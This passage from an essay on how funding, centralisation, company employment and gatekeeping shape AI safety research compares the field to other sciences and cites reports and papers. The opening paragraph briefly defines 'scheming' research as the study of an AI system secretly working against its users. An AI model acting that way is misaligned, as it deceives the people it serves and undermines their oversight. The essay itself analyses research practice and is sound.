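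Research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly works against its users, may be more at risk. Transformer quotes a paper that compares this research to ape-language studies from 50 years ago and warns that a small set of overlapping authors from one tight-knit community writes most of it. In biology, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims about drugs and genes with separate large-scale experiments, and found that claims from more centralised communities were less likely to hold up. This correlation comes from a very different field, but it supports asking people outside the group to check the research.

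Zollman's more specific worry, that a community can go wrong by sharing its results, probably doesn't apply to AI safety as a whole. His effect nearly vanished in large communities, and Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors whose conference papers dealt only with safety. Unpopular approaches also tend to survive. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, researchers kept publishing on the mathematics of idealised agents after donors had largely lost interest. The effect could still occur in a theoretical specialty with a dozen people, where one discouraging result might persuade all of them to stop.

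### Funders choosing methods

AI safety meets the conditions for the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled. MATS and ARENA train many new researchers and get much of their money from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. These programmes could spread the donors' preferred methods just by choosing mentors who already use them.

Cheap methods have an extra advantage in AI safety, as they did in heart-drug research. *Studying People to Study AI* says that a rigorous study of how people use AI costs more than a computational paper, and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It argues that large grant programmes have mainly supported technical work. If a funder judges projects by papers per dollar, studies with human participants will usually lose, even when they would answer the more important question.

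Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, is a harder case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the enthusiasm for one branch of it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that papers on this branch rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but traced only about $1 million in grants to interpretability. Its grant data are too incomplete to rule out philanthropy as a cause of the growth. They include about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient gave in 2025 alone. Companies also pay their own researchers, so they can promote a method without making any grants.

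### Silence, tenure and company jobs

Few AI safety researchers have tenure, and one funder provides most of the field's charitable money. Both conditions should make them more cautious than professors, though the lack of tenure may matter less than expected, because tenure made hardly any difference to how reluctant psychologists were to share controversial beliefs.

Not knowing why funders reject applicants may matter more. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on safety, held calls with 311 of them before it ran out of funding. In the comments on *Arkose is closing*, a reader regretted that funders reveal so little about why they turn groups down. Nothing suggests that Arkose had offended anyone, but if funders don't explain their refusals, other grantees may wonder whether an unpopular opinion would count against them.

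Technical researchers can stop depending on a grantmaker by joining an AI company, where the pay is much better. Transformer puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. Even researchers who never leave can speak more freely if a company would hire them. Having this option helps policy researchers less, and it doesn't help people whose work is criticising the companies.

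The move may only change what people keep quiet about. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers mainly for how they would look. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start, which is a form of topic avoidance. A former researcher also said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. These accounts come from former staff of one company, but they describe employer pressure more directly than most testimony about grantmakers describes funder pressure.

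The companies and the philanthropists sometimes fund research together. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million to which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed alongside several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn. A researcher who wants to be independent of both has fewer options than a list of funders suggests, though government grants help.

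### Does gatekeeping help a young field?

Azoulay and Graff Zivin, writing on ProMarket, suggest two ways gatekeeping could help a new field. Shared assumptions and methods may let researchers build on one another's work. The chance to control where the field goes may also persuade people to take the risk of starting it.

AI safety offers some support for the first reason. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned broad worries into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces a line from it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. By its rough count, papers on that method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. But companies also found the method useful for their products. And the 2016 paper could persuade people to work on its problems without anyone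 excluding other approaches, so a young field may need a shared agenda more than gatekeepers.

The second reason seems weaker. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so the people who started the field did take a risk. Most would probably say they took it because they thought AI was dangerous, not because they hoped to run a field.

That history does support a different argument for separate institutions, which is that there might have been very little alignment research if mainstream computer scientists had controlled all the money. *The role of academia in AI safety* says that the early community relied on independent centres because it thought universities were not ready for the task. Speed is another advantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three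 months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

*The median researcher problem*, a LessWrong post, makes the bolder claim that average researchers largely decide which ideas spread through a field, so a small community of unusually able people can fairly easily do better than the whole field. Commenters replied that plenty of academics are clever and know statistics too, and that it is harder to start a university career than a blog. One called such stories about a superior in-group "self-serving nonsense". That is harsh, but the post's claim needs evidence that the small community picks better ideas, and nobody in the discussion had much.

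Other researchers think AI safety has suffered from its separation. Transformer reports that natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so "rediscover" existing methods. Krueger found that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because people the group doesn't talk to are the most likely to notice a mistake its members share.

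Early mistakes can also become harder to undo as a field grows. Suppose 40 of a field's 50 researchers hold a mistaken assumption, and the field doubles in size four times. If the existing researchers choose and train all the newcomers, who then think as their teachers do, 640 of the 800 researchers will hold it. If instead half of each new group comes from outside, and only a fifth of those outsiders hold the assumption, the proportion who hold it falls from 80 to 39 per cent. Fast growth can therefore spread an error or dilute it, depending on who chooses the newcomers.

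AI safety can at least change direction. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, philosophical foundations and strategy fall from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical work rises to about 60 per cent. The first period contains only nine events, so its percentage is imprecise, but the shift is too large to be due to chance. If the founders tried to keep everyone working on their preferred problems, they failed. It is harder to tell whether their basic assumptions about the danger have faced an equally serious challenge, because people who reject those assumptions often work on something else.

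The case for gatekeeping is also weaker now than it was in 2005. The field has research agendas, training programmes and thousands of authors, so it no longer needs a few people to keep it coherent. Some selection will always be necessary, because nobody can fund or read everything. But funding a competent critic of the main approaches now carries much less risk of causing confusion than it did when only a handful of people worked on the problem.
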